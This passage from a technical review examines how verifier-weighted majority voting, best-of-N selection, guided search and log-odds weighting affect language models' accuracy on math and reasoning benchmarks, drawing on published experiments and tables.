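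Bondarenko and colleagues also built the verifier into the generator. After each solution, they add a short question about whether it is correct, and one extra output layer turns the model's internal values into a score. This takes about as much computation as generating one more token per sample. They trained the layer on the generator's answers to the MATH training problems, so this verifier, too, was trained on solutions from the generator it scores and on problems like those in the test.

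| $N$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Weighted vote | 69.9% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 77.5% | 78.2% |

Weighting helps most with two samples, where a majority vote is no better than a single sample because two different answers tie. A weighted vote picks the one with the higher score, as best-of-N does. With more samples, the majority vote improves and the gain from weighting shrinks to 0.7 percentage points, or three or four of the 500 problems. A weighted vote over six samples is as accurate as a majority vote over eight.

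The weighted vote leads at every $N$ above 1, but these leads are not independent evidence because all the results come from random draws from the same 16 solutions per problem. An unusual set of solutions would affect every column.

Bondarenko and colleagues describe the result with eight samples as a 10% improvement over the baseline, greedy decoding, which got 71.0%. That 10% is relative; the absolute gain is 7.2 percentage points, of which plain majority voting gives 6.5 and weighting adds the other 0.7.

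### Two reports of no gain

Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement when they weighted votes by their PRM's scores, but they give no figures. They appear to be comparing against best-of-N, which beat majority voting by more than 8 points at their largest number of samples. A weighted vote that only matched best-of-N would therefore still have been far better than an unweighted one.

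In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report the same outcome on smaller models. They trained a generator over several rounds on its own correct solutions, and a verifier on both the correct and the wrong ones. On GSM8K, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 generator, best-of-N with this verifier was much more accurate than a majority vote for up to 64 samples. They also tried weighted majority voting and saw no gain, but again give no figures.

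The type of score may explain this result. Their verifier is itself a language model, and it scores a solution by the probability of writing it. Such probabilities are products over all the tokens, so they differ enormously between samples. Take two solutions of 100 tokens, one with an average token probability of 0.90 and the other with 0.85. The first is about 300 times as probable as the second:

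$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.85}\right)^{100}\approx 300.$$

If Hosseini and colleagues used these probabilities directly as weights, one sample would usually outweigh all the others and the weighted vote would return the same answer as best-of-N. This is a guess, because they don't say how they converted scores into weights. If it is right, less unequal weights might have produced a gain.

Without figures, we also can't rule out a small effect. Lightman and colleagues used 500 problems, so a gain of half a percentage point would be two or three problems, which they could reasonably have called unnoticeable.

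### When is the gain large?

The gain from weighting depends on the verifier and on which rule we compare with. Weighting adds nothing to the majority vote if the verifier gives every sample the same score, and nothing to best-of-N if the verifier is perfect. Between these extremes, a better verifier tends to increase the gain over the majority vote and reduce the gain over best-of-N.

The clearest example of a near-perfect verifier comes from outside mathematics. Li and colleagues also tested code-davinci-002 on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. The majority vote got 43.8%, while best-of-N and the weighted vote both got 95.9%. On GSM8K, with the same generator but a much weaker verifier, the weighted vote beat best-of-N by 16.4 points and the majority vote by only 2.3.

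Two results on GSM8K suggest that the gain from weighting depends on the verifier. Majority voting was about equally accurate with code-davinci-002, which Li and colleagues used (80.0%), and with the fine-tuned generator of Uesato and colleagues (77.7%), at nearly the same number of samples. Weighting added 2.3 points to the first result and 7.5 to the second. Li and colleagues trained a small verifier on samples from 1,000 problems, while Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter one on samples from about 7,000. The generators also differed, so the verifier may not account for the whole difference in gains.

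The gap between coverage and the majority vote also limits the gain. On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 1.4 points, which is too small for even a perfect verifier to repeat the gains of 2022. The gap is larger on hard contests, but the problem sets are so small that a real gain of 1 or 2 points is difficult to detect.

Weighting can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the accuracy figures show only the balance:

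$$\text{gain}=\Pr(\text{wrong answer made right})-\Pr(\text{right answer made wrong}).$$

A gain of 2 points could mean that weighting corrected the answers to 2% of the problems and made none wrong, or that it corrected 10% and made 8% wrong. In the second case, a better verifier could add up to 8 points by keeping the answers that were already right. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to report how often the weighted and unweighted votes disagree on each benchmark, and how often each is right when they do.

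## What happens at hundreds or thousands of samples?

Most of the comparisons so far stop at about 100 samples. The claim that a weighted vote's accuracy holds up beyond that could mean it doesn't fall, keeps rising, or approaches coverage. In the few experiments that go further, accuracy mostly doesn't fall. On harder problems it kept rising up to a few hundred samples, but in the one test with thousands it stayed far below coverage.

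### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown and colleagues tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with 10,000 samples per problem, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored the samples. The majority vote, best-of-N and the weighted vote all improved, then levelled off at around 100 samples (the paper's abstract gives the figure as several hundred).

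On MATH with the smaller model, accuracy barely rose between 100 and 10,000 samples, even under the rule that improved most, which the paper doesn't name. The gap between that rule's accuracy and coverage widened from 42 points to 57.

The gap widens because later samples add to coverage mainly on problems where correct answers are rare. If one sample in 1,000 is correct, 100 samples include a correct one about 10% of the time, while 10,000 almost always do. But more samples don't change which answer a weighted vote settles on. If the most common wrong answer makes up 10% of the samples, the correct answer wins only if its mean score is more than 100 times as high as the wrong answer's.

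Part of the gap probably isn't real, because 10,000 attempts are enough to hit many short answers by luck. Brown and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, which has a fiftieth of the parameters of the smaller Llama model. It solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample, yet its coverage with 10,000 samples was 57%. Such a small model probably didn't find valid solutions to more than half of a set of competition problems, and a good verifier should give lucky guesses low scores. Luck presumably explains less of the Llama models' coverage, but we don't know how much, since the researchers checked the reasoning only on GSM8K. One GSM8K problem has a wrong reference answer, which the 8-billion-parameter model reached in at least three samples, so the problem counts as solved in the coverage figure.

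The experiment may also understate what weighting can do if the scores were nearly equal. Suppose every score fell between 0.14 and 0.16 (invented numbers). No answer could then overtake a rival with more than 1.14 times as many votes, so the weighted vote would almost always agree with the majority vote. This is a guess, because Brown and colleagues don't report how widely ArmoRM's scores varied. Nearly equal scores also can't fully explain why weighted voting levelled off, because best-of-N levelled off too, and it depends only on the order of the scores.

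A better verifier might have moved the plateau. When Yano and colleagues rescored these samples with reward models from 2025, average best-of-N accuracy was higher at 8,192 samples than at 32. The samples are public, so anyone could repeat the weighted vote on them with newer or rescaled scores.

### A few hundred samples

Wu and colleagues went up to 256 samples per problem with a more specialised verifier, a 34-billion-parameter PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic step labels. Their main generators were Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, all fine-tuned on the same set of worked solutions. These are the results on MATH500 with plain, independent samples:

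| Generator | $N$ | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote | Weighted vote with $8N$ samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 32 | 41.0% | 41.7% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 36.1% | 40.3% | 39.7% | 42.8% |
| Llemma-34B | 8 | 39.9% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 46.7% |

For the two 7-billion-parameter models, going from 32 samples to 256 raised accuracy by 2.0 and 3.1 points, or about 10 and 15 problems, so accuracy doesn't always plateau near 100 samples. The plateau came earlier on GSM8K than on MATH. Wu and colleagues suggest that on easy problems the correct answer already has most of the probability, while on hard ones the samples are spread over more answers and the vote takes more samples to settle.

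The level of the plateau depends on the generator. In weighted votes on GSM8K with Pythia models of several sizes, many samples from a small model did better than a few from a large one when compute was low. With more compute, the small models' accuracy levelled off and the larger models overtook them. On MATH500, Llemma-7B stayed ahead of Llemma-34B at equal compute until the 7B model had used 128 samples.

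These compute figures leave out the verifier. The paper lists the same compute for a majority vote and a weighted vote over the same samples, although the verifier has nearly five times as many parameters as the smaller generators. The omission matters little when comparing two weighted votes over a similar number of tokens, but it makes weighting seem to require no extra compute.

Neither study shows best-of-N falling while the weighted vote holds steady. With Llama3-8B-Instruct as the generator, Wu and colleagues got their best results from plain samples under any rule by using best-of-N with 256 samples, which scored 41.9% on MATH500 and 89.7% on GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues saw a decline only after 400 samples, so 256 may be too few to show one. Montgomery and colleagues saw the two rules diverge on AIME problems, but their test stopped at 128 samples.

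Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, also tested up to 256 samples, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and a PRM trained on automatic labels. They label the method "best-of-N" in their charts, but they added up the scores of samples with the same answer, which makes it a weighted vote. They don't compare it with ordinary best-of-N. They sorted the MATH500 questions into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them, and tried 4, 16, 64 and 256 samples on each group. On the two easiest groups, where a larger search might find more false positives, the weighted vote showed no sign of getting worse with more samples.

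Beam search did get worse on those groups. In beam search, the generator proposes several next steps for each partial solution, and the search keeps only the steps with the highest PRM scores. Snell and colleagues chose among the finished solutions with the same weighted vote, so the difference came from the candidates. Some ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Voting limits the influence of false positives when they are rare, but it helps little when the search makes them common.

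On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method made much progress at any budget. We would expect this if the correct answer appears too rarely for its total score to exceed that of a more common wrong answer.

Accuracy can also fall with more votes. Chen and colleagues saw this on fact-checking questions even when they left out the samples that a language model rejected. The evidence that weighted voting doesn't lose accuracy comes from a handful of mathematics experiments, and only the one by Brown and colleagues used thousands of samples.

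### Drawing better samples

More samples from the same generator can't raise the limit accuracy, but samples from a different distribution can. The most direct way to change the distribution is to train the generator. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a version of the same size trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 to reason at length. Even with 256 samples, the ordinary model was less accurate than the reasoning model. The comparison used no trained verifier, so it doesn't show how far a weighted vote would have narrowed the gap.

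Snell and colleagues fine-tuned their generator to revise its own earlier attempts. About 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next attempt, so they chose among all the attempts instead of taking the last one. They also varied the mix of revisions and fresh attempts with the difficulty of the question. With the best mix, 64 attempts did better than 256 independent ones. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and didn't count those samples in the comparison.

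A third approach leaves the generator alone and uses the verifier to decide which partial solutions to continue. Wu and colleagues do this with a tree search called REBASE (short for reward balanced search):

1. Draw $N$ first steps from the generator.
2. Score each step with the PRM.
3. Divide the budget among the steps, giving more continuations to those with higher scores.
4. Draw the continuations and return to step 2, reducing the budget by one for each finished solution, until the budget is used up.

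If the remaining budget is $B$ and step $j$ has score $R_j$, its number of continuations is

$$W_j=\operatorname{round}\!\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T}}\right),$$

with $T=0.1$ in their experiments. Suppose the budget is 4 and four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The formula gives them 2, 1, 1 and 0 continuations. The weakest step is dropped, but the best one doesn't take the whole budget, as it might in a beam search.

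On MATH500, REBASE with 32 solutions beat plain sampling with many more. The number of solutions is in brackets.

| Generator | Plain samples, weighted vote | REBASE, majority vote | REBASE, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 45.5% (256) | 46.1% (32) | 46.8% (32) |
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% (256) | 44.1% (32) | 45.0% (32) |
| Llemma-34B | 46.7% (64) | – | 49.2% (32) |

For the two smaller models, REBASE used about a seventh as much generator compute as plain sampling. The middle column shows that the improvement came from the REBASE solutions themselves, since an unweighted vote over 32 of them beat a weighted vote over 256 plain samples.

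Weighting added less than a point to the REBASE votes, compared with 2.5 and 3.6 points for plain samples from the same two models. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, weighting lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 43.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the solutions left after the search have fairly high and similar scores, so weighting them makes little difference. The search has also already used the verifier's scores, so weighting the vote applies them, including any errors, a second time.

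REBASE levels off too, but later and at a higher accuracy. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, a weighted vote over 128 REBASE solutions reached 47.4% on MATH500, 5.5 points above the best result from plain samples. With the two Llemma models, nearly all the gain on MATH came from problems at difficulty levels 3 to 5. The theorems about the limit assume independent samples, so they don't apply directly to REBASE, whose solutions can share early steps. If many solutions branch from one mistaken step, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent solutions.

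### Using the verifier while the solution is written

Fadeeva and colleagues combine guidance from a verifier with independent solutions. Their method, Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency (VGSC), builds each solution one step at a time:

1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. A PRM estimates the probability $V$ that the step is correct. A second model estimates the probability $\hat Q$ that a solution continuing from there will reach the right answer.
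3. The method accepts the step with probability $(V\hat Q)^\alpha$. If it rejects the step, the generator proposes another.
4. After five rejections, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with a higher acceptance probability.

It builds five solutions this way and takes a plain majority vote. It uses the second estimate because a correct step can be useless. In one example, beam search guided by $V$ alone kept working out further terms of a sequence, all correct, but never began the argument the problem needed.

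A larger exponent $\alpha$ makes the method stricter. A step with $V=0.9$ and $\hat Q=0.7$ has a 63% chance of acceptance at $\alpha=1$ but a 1% chance at $\alpha=10$.

VGSC is closely related to the weighted vote. If both estimates were exact and no step ever had five rejections, then at $\alpha=1$ the method would write each solution with probability proportional to the generator's probability of writing it times the verifier's score for it. Each answer's frequency would then equal its share of a weighted vote over plain samples in the limit, so a majority vote over guided solutions would settle on the same answer as the weighted vote. At $\alpha=1$, guidance can reduce the number of samples needed, but in theory it doesn't change the limit. A larger $\alpha$ does change it, much as raising the scores to a power does in an ordinary weighted vote.

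The results fit this account. The table shows accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the generator and a 7-billion-parameter PRM.

| Benchmark | Majority vote, 25 samples | Weighted vote, 25 samples | VGSC, $\alpha=1$ | VGSC, $\alpha=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 81.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7% | 43.6% | 43.3% | 45.0% |
| ScienceQA | 63.4% | 67.0% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
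| CommonsenseQA | 46.6% | 49.8% | 51.1% | 54.5% |
| Knights & Knaves (logic) | 56.0% | 56.2% | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Average | 56.2% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 63.1% |

At $\alpha=1$ the average is almost the same as for the weighted vote, with about 23% less compute. At $\alpha=10$ it is 3.7 points higher, with about 15% more compute.

That gain is probably somewhat overstated. It comes from the best of four values of $\alpha$ on the test questions themselves, and the weighted vote in the table multiplies the step scores. Using the minimum step score instead raises the weighted vote's average to 61.1% and reduces the gain to 2.0 points. On the two mathematics benchmarks, VGSC gains only 0.6 and 1.4 points. Without a comparison to a weighted vote that raises its scores to the tenth power, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from stricter weighting and how much from guiding the generator. With only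 25 plain samples, though, such steep weights would often let one or two samples decide the vote, and drawing solutions from the stricter distribution avoids this.

The method also departs from its theory at the stricter settings. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after five proposals is small when the method rarely rejects all five. In practice it rejected all five at 46% of steps with $\alpha=1$ and at 67% with $\alpha=10$, averaged over the benchmarks. The best results therefore came from a setting where the method usually had to choose among rejected steps.

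With other models the advantage varied a great deal. These are averages over the same five benchmarks, with $\alpha=10$ throughout:

| Generator | Verifier | One sample | Weighted vote, 25 samples | VGSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7B PRM | 34.1% | 55.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 7B PRM | 47.9% | 59.4% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7B PRM | 58.8% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | small network reading the generator's internal values | 42.1% | 55.0% | 54.9% |

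With the 7-billion-parameter PRM, guidance helped most when the generator's single-sample accuracy was lowest, although three generators are too few to establish a pattern. The large gain with Llama took more than twice the compute of the weighted vote. With the small verifier, VGSC matched the weighted vote's accuracy using 29% less compute.

Guidance can help weak generators because it raises coverage, the number of problems with at least one correct sample. With plain sampling, coverage was 80 on 100 problems from MATH and 46 on 100 from OlympiadBench. The weighted vote got 78 and 45 of these right, so better weights could have added at most two problems on the first set and one on the second. Guidance with VGSC at $\alpha=5$ raised coverage to 85 and 52, and accuracy to 80 and 47.

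A bad verifier can also steer generation towards wrong answers. One ScienceQA question asks whether the word "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The answer is yes, because "pink" comes between them in the alphabet. The verifier gave higher scores to solutions that looked for a connection in meaning and answered no. A majority vote over plain samples was right, while the weighted vote and VGSC were both wrong.

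Fadeeva and colleagues tested budgets only up to 64 plain samples per problem, or eight guided solutions with eight proposals per step. In that range, VGSC stayed among the best methods at most budgets, while beam search began to decline on the two benchmarks outside the PRM's training data. It is still unknown whether guided solutions would keep their advantage over a weighted vote with hundreds of samples.

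## How much should each vote count?

Most of the weighted votes so far used the verifier's raw score as the weight, so a sample scored 0.8 counted twice as much as one scored 0.4. If the scores are calibrated, the totals estimate how often the generator reaches each answer with a correct solution. But we usually want the answer most likely to be right, which calls for different weights. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived them in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*.

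### The best weight if samples are independent

Suppose a problem has $m$ candidate answers, exactly one of which is correct, and all are equally likely to be correct before we look at the samples. The generator gives the correct answer with probability $q$ and spreads its mistakes evenly, so it gives each wrong answer with probability $(1-q)/(m-1)$. Let $f_1(r)$ be how common the score $r$ is among correct samples, and $f_0(r)$ the same for wrong samples. Suppose also that the samples are independent once we know which answer is correct.

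If the correct answer is $a$, the probability of the answers and scores we observe is

$$\prod_{i\,:\,a_i=a} q\,f_1(r_i)\;\prod_{i\,:\,a_i\ne a}\frac{1-q}{m-1}\,f_0(r_i).$$

The best choice is the $a$ that makes this largest. We can divide by the product of $\frac{1-q}{m-1}f_0(r_i)$ over all $N$ samples, because that product is the same for every candidate. This leaves one factor for each sample that ends in $a$, and taking logarithms turns the factors into a sum of weights:

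$$w(r)=\log\frac{f_1(r)}{f_0(r)}+\log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}.$$

So the best rule is still a weighted vote, with a weight that depends on both the verifier and the generator. The log-likelihood ratio $\log(f_1/f_0)$ is the evidence from the verifier's score. The other term is the weight of the generator's vote before scoring. If the generator is right 40% of the time and there are ten candidate answers, that term is $\log 6$. A score three times as common among correct samples as among wrong ones adds $\log 3$. The total is $\log 18$, so this sample multiplies the odds of its answer against any rival by 18.

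The formula becomes simpler if the score is calibrated on the problem at hand. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sample with score $r$ is correct are then

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{f_1(r)}{f_0(r)}.$$

Substituting this into the weight makes $q$ cancel:

$$w(r)=\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\log(m-1).$$

A calibrated score already takes the generator's success rate into account, so we need only the score's log-odds and the number of candidates.

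### An older result about juries

With two candidates, $\log(m-1)$ is zero and the weight is the log-odds. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived this weight for human voters in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Their examples include a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments, who share a goal but differ in how well they judge. If the voters are independent and voter $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, the best rule gives voter $i$ the weight $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker voters to outvote the stronger one.

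*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that log-odds weights help more when voters differ more in accuracy. For $K$ independent voters whose accuracies are close to one half, the standard bound on the chance of a wrong decision is $e^{-E}$, and log-odds weights increase $E$ by about $2K$ times the variance of the accuracies. If 50 voters guess at random and another 50 are right 70% of the time, the bound falls from 14% with equal weights to 2% with log-odds weights. If all the voters are equally accurate, the log-odds weights are equal and the bound stays the same.

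*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to several options, which adds the same $\log(m-1)$ as above. The paper concludes that a plain majority vote is best for repeated samples from one model, since every sample has the same accuracy. This holds when we know only the answers, but with a verifier's scores we can identify samples that are more likely to be right, even though they all come from the same model.

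A verifier's score is more like a stated probability than a voter's track record. *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* (Dietrich, 2006) covers voters who each report a probability that one of two options is correct. Under independence and one further assumption, the best rule sums the log-odds of these probabilities, and we don't need to know how competent each voter is.

### Three lukewarm votes against one confident vote

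Suppose a problem has two candidate answers. Three samples scored 0.5 support one of them, and a single sample scored 0.99 supports the other.

| | Three samples scored 0.5 | One sample scored 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| Sum of log-odds | 0 | 4.6 |

The raw weighted vote selects the answer with three votes, while the log-odds vote selects the other. If the scores are calibrated, the log-odds choice is justified, because with two candidates, a sample that has an even chance of being correct gives no evidence for either answer, and neither do three such samples.

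With eleven candidates, each vote gains $\log 10\approx 2.3$, and the three samples now win by 6.91 to 6.90. Agreement is stronger evidence here because three samples that make mistakes independently are unlikely to all choose the same one of ten wrong answers.

In the earlier example with ten samples and three answers, the totals become 7.6 for the correct answer 42, 0.4 for the most common answer 36, and 4.2 for the stray answer 17. As with raw scores, 42 wins, but 17 moves from last place to second.

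### Votes that count against an answer

A raw score between 0 and 1, or any power of it, never lowers an answer's total. The log-odds weight does lower it when the score is below $1/m$. A random guess among $m$ candidates is right with probability $1/m$, so a sample less reliable than a guess is evidence against its own answer. Suppose there are two candidates, and ten samples scored at 0.1 each give one answer while a single sample scored at 0.6 gives the other. With raw scores, the first answer wins by 1.0 to 0.6. With log-odds weights, the first answer totals $-22$ and the second 0.4, so the second wins.

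Allowing negative weights can correct a mistake shared by many samples when raw scores can't. In an earlier example, 30% of samples were correct, with a mean score of 0.6, and 70% shared a wrong answer, with a mean score of 0.35. The vote picks the answer with the largest product of frequency and mean weight, so with raw scores the wrong answer wins, 0.245 to 0.18. If 0.2 is subtracted from every score before summing, the correct answer wins, 0.12 to 0.105. The subtraction lowers the wrong answer's total more because more samples share that answer.

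However, if subtracting too much makes every total negative, each extra vote lowers an answer's total and a single stray sample can win, as in the earlier ten-sample example.

### Scores that are too high

The log-odds formula needs calibrated scores, but PRM scores are often too high. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that even state-of-the-art PRMs could be too optimistic, particularly on hard problems unlike their training data, and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) describes overestimation as typical. One cause is that many PRMs learn how likely one generator is to finish a solution correctly, and researchers then use them to score another generator's solutions. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that this mismatch can inflate scores systematically. A weak generator may fail after a step from which the generator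 used in training would usually have recovered.

Errors in the scores do more harm when we weight votes by log-odds than when we weight them by raw score. If a sample has a 70% chance of being correct but scores 0.99, its raw weight is 1.4 times too large. With two candidates, its log-odds weight is 4.6 instead of 0.85, which is more than five times too large. A score of exactly 1 would have infinite weight and decide the vote alone, so in practice we would have to cap scores just below 1. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) discusses the problem of infinite weights for voters whose accuracy we estimate from a few past decisions.

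We could recalibrate the scores first, and both *Know What You Don't Know* and *Distributional Process Reward Models* propose ways to do so. Kuang and colleagues instead fitted the weights directly, using problems with known answers. They tried three versions:

- Logit weights are the score's log-odds minus a constant, $w(r)=\log\frac{r}{1-r}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}$. The weight is zero at $r=b$, and a search finds the $b$ that gives the most correct votes on the labelled problems.
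- Linear weights are $w(r)=r-b$, with $b$ found in the same way.
- Density-estimate weights use the full formula. Smooth curves fitted to the labelled scores give $f_1$ and $f_0$. For each new problem, the mean of its samples' recalibrated scores gives an estimate of $q$.

A single constant can correct scores that are too high or too spread out, provided that the distortion and the number of candidates are about the same on every problem. Suppose a sample's true log-odds of being correct are $\alpha L+\beta$, where $L$ is the log-odds of its score and $\alpha$ is positive. The best weight is then $\alpha L+\beta+\log(m-1)$. Dividing every weight by $\alpha$ doesn't change the winner, and it leaves $L$ plus a constant, which is a logit weight for some $b$.

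The linear version also has some theoretical support. Berend and Kontorovich point out that $p-\tfrac12$ is a first-order approximation to the log-odds around one half, up to a constant factor. It is good for middling scores but poor near 0 and 1, where the linear weights stay bounded while the log-odds diverge.

### Five generators and seven verifiers

Kuang and colleagues tested these weights with every combination of five generators (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) and seven PRMs. Their main test used the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with 32 samples per problem. They fitted the weights on 1,000 problems and tested them on about 5,500 others. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the generators, for the five PRMs they report in detail. The "ideal" weights use the formula with $f_1$, $f_0$ and $q$ estimated separately for each test problem from the true labels of its samples.

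| PRM | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Raw weighted vote | Density-estimate | Linear | Logit | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 57.6% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 60.2% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
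| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2% | 65.3% | 63.5% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 65.9% | 68.4% |

The majority vote ignores the PRM, so its average should be the same in every row. It is higher in the Skywork row because two of the generators have different majority-vote figures there, which suggests that those figures came from different samples. We can still compare the rules within that row.

With Qwen-PRM800K, best-of-N was 4.4 points below the majority vote, and no practical weighting gained more than half a point. With Qwen-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-1.5B, best-of-N beat the raw weighted vote by 1.0 and 1.8 points, but voting with logit weights beat best-of-N by 1.5 and 0.6 points. A raw weighted vote can therefore give a good verifier too little influence, because many mediocre samples can outvote a few excellent ones.

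Linear weights did almost as well as logit weights, within 0.7 points for every PRM. Both subtract a fitted constant, and the raw vote doesn't. So most of the gain seems to come from letting low scores count against an answer, and little from the logarithm. When Kuang and colleagues searched for the best linear constant between $-1$ and 1, it was positive for every generator. (The logit search allowed only values from 0 to 1, so a positive result there proves nothing.)

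The gain varied widely across generators. With the four PRMs other than Qwen-PRM800K, logit weights added 3.5 to 6.1 points to the raw weighted vote for the two DeepSeek generators. For the other three, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.7.

The DeepSeek results are oddly low. On MATH500, a majority vote over 112 samples from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 57.0%, whereas Wang, Wang and colleagues got 94.8% using best-of-8 with a model of that size distilled from DeepSeek's R1. If the models are similar, a tight length limit may have cut off many solutions before they reached an answer. That would add many low-scoring votes for meaningless answers, and negative weights help most with such votes. This is a guess, but if it is right, the gain from negative weights would be smaller when solutions are not cut off.

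The main test may also overstate the verifiers' performance, because generators and PRMs often train on the same problems it uses. Mistral-7B's majority vote got 51.3% on these problems and 29.3% on MATH500, as we would expect if it had trained on them. On MATH500, with 112 samples per problem and weights fitted on 100 problems, logit weights added 2.4 points to the raw weighted vote with Qwen-PRM-7B. With the other four PRMs in the table, the change was between $-0.1$ and 0.7 points. Only 300 problems remained for testing, so 0.7 points is about two problems per generator.

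Kuang and colleagues emphasise the savings in compute. Averaged over all 35 combinations, logit weights overtook the raw weighted vote with about 37% of the compute on MATH and 21% on MATH500. The MATH500 figure looks dramatic because accuracy is nearly flat in that range. Going from about 24 samples to 112 adds very little, so even a small gain in accuracy is equivalent to many extra samples.

They also tested the weights on the generator's own scores, produced using the method of Taubenfeld and colleagues. On MATH500, best-of-N with these scores got 36.7%, far below the 61.3% of both the majority vote and the raw weighted vote. Logit weights got 62.0%, so the fitted constant did no harm with these poor scores but helped little.

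### Other subjects

To test other subjects, Kuang and colleagues used questions from MMLU-Pro, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator and a PRM called VersaPRM. They drew 16 samples per question, fitted the weights on 50 questions in each of eleven subjects, including mathematics, and tested them on about 100 more.

| Rule | Fitted on the same subject | Fitted on another subject |
|---|---|---|
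| Majority vote | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Best-of-N | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Raw weighted vote | 57.7% | 57.6% |
| Density-estimate weights | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| Linear weights | 58.7% | 57.8% |
| Logit weights | 58.8% | 58.2% |

The first three rules need no fitting, and their two columns differ slightly only because the averages cover the subjects differently. Logit weights gained 1.1 points over the raw weighted vote when fitted on the same subject, and about half as much when fitted on another. The gain from fitting on another subject was positive for all eleven choices of fitting subject, though it was only 0.1 points in philosophy.

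Results for single subjects varied more. Logit weights raised accuracy from 48.5% to 53.5% in philosophy but lowered it from 46.0% to 44.0% in history. Each subject had about 100 questions, so these changes amount to about five questions in philosophy and two in history.

### The best weights differ between problems

Ideal weights beat logit weights by 2.5 to 4.1 points on MATH and by 17 points on the MMLU-Pro questions. They can't be used in practice because computing them requires the correct answers. Their results may also overstate what perfect knowledge of the verifier would achieve, because the density curves are fitted to the same samples whose votes are counted. If the samples for a wrong answer happen to share unusual scores, the curves can separate them from the correct samples.

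Overfitting probably explains only part of the gap. Kuang and colleagues compared the curve fitted to the whole dataset with the best curve for each problem and found large differences. For example, a score of 0.6 might be strong evidence that an answer is correct on a problem where most wrong samples score 0.2, but weak evidence where most score 0.7. The researchers also trained a model to predict the best curve for each problem, but it didn't generalise.

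This variation harms density-estimate weights most. For most PRMs, the average error in the estimate of $q$ was above 0.2. With ten candidates and a true success rate of 0.3, the generator's term should be 1.35. Estimating that rate as 0.1 makes the term zero, so agreement alone adds nothing to an answer's score.

An experiment with artificial scores supports this explanation. Kuang and colleagues kept the real samples but drew every correct sample's score from one fixed distribution and every wrong sample's score from another. Density-estimate weights then became the best practical choice, with 57.1% accuracy against 55.8% for logit weights and 54.9% for the raw weighted vote. The full formula therefore helps when scores follow the same distributions on every problem. Scores from real PRMs follow different distributions on different problems, so a single constant chosen for accuracy works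 better.

### Are the samples independent?

The program draws each sample separately, so the samples for a given problem are independent. The derivation makes the stronger assumption that they are independent given only the correct answer. But some problems may make a particular mistake likely, and we don't know beforehand which ones do. If one sample contains that mistake, others probably will too.

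Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both kinds of dependence. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Once they removed the average error for each question and run, errors of different samples were almost uncorrelated, between $-0.010$ and $0.032$ depending on the model. Across questions, the errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. With a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent samples that $N$ samples are worth is

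$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

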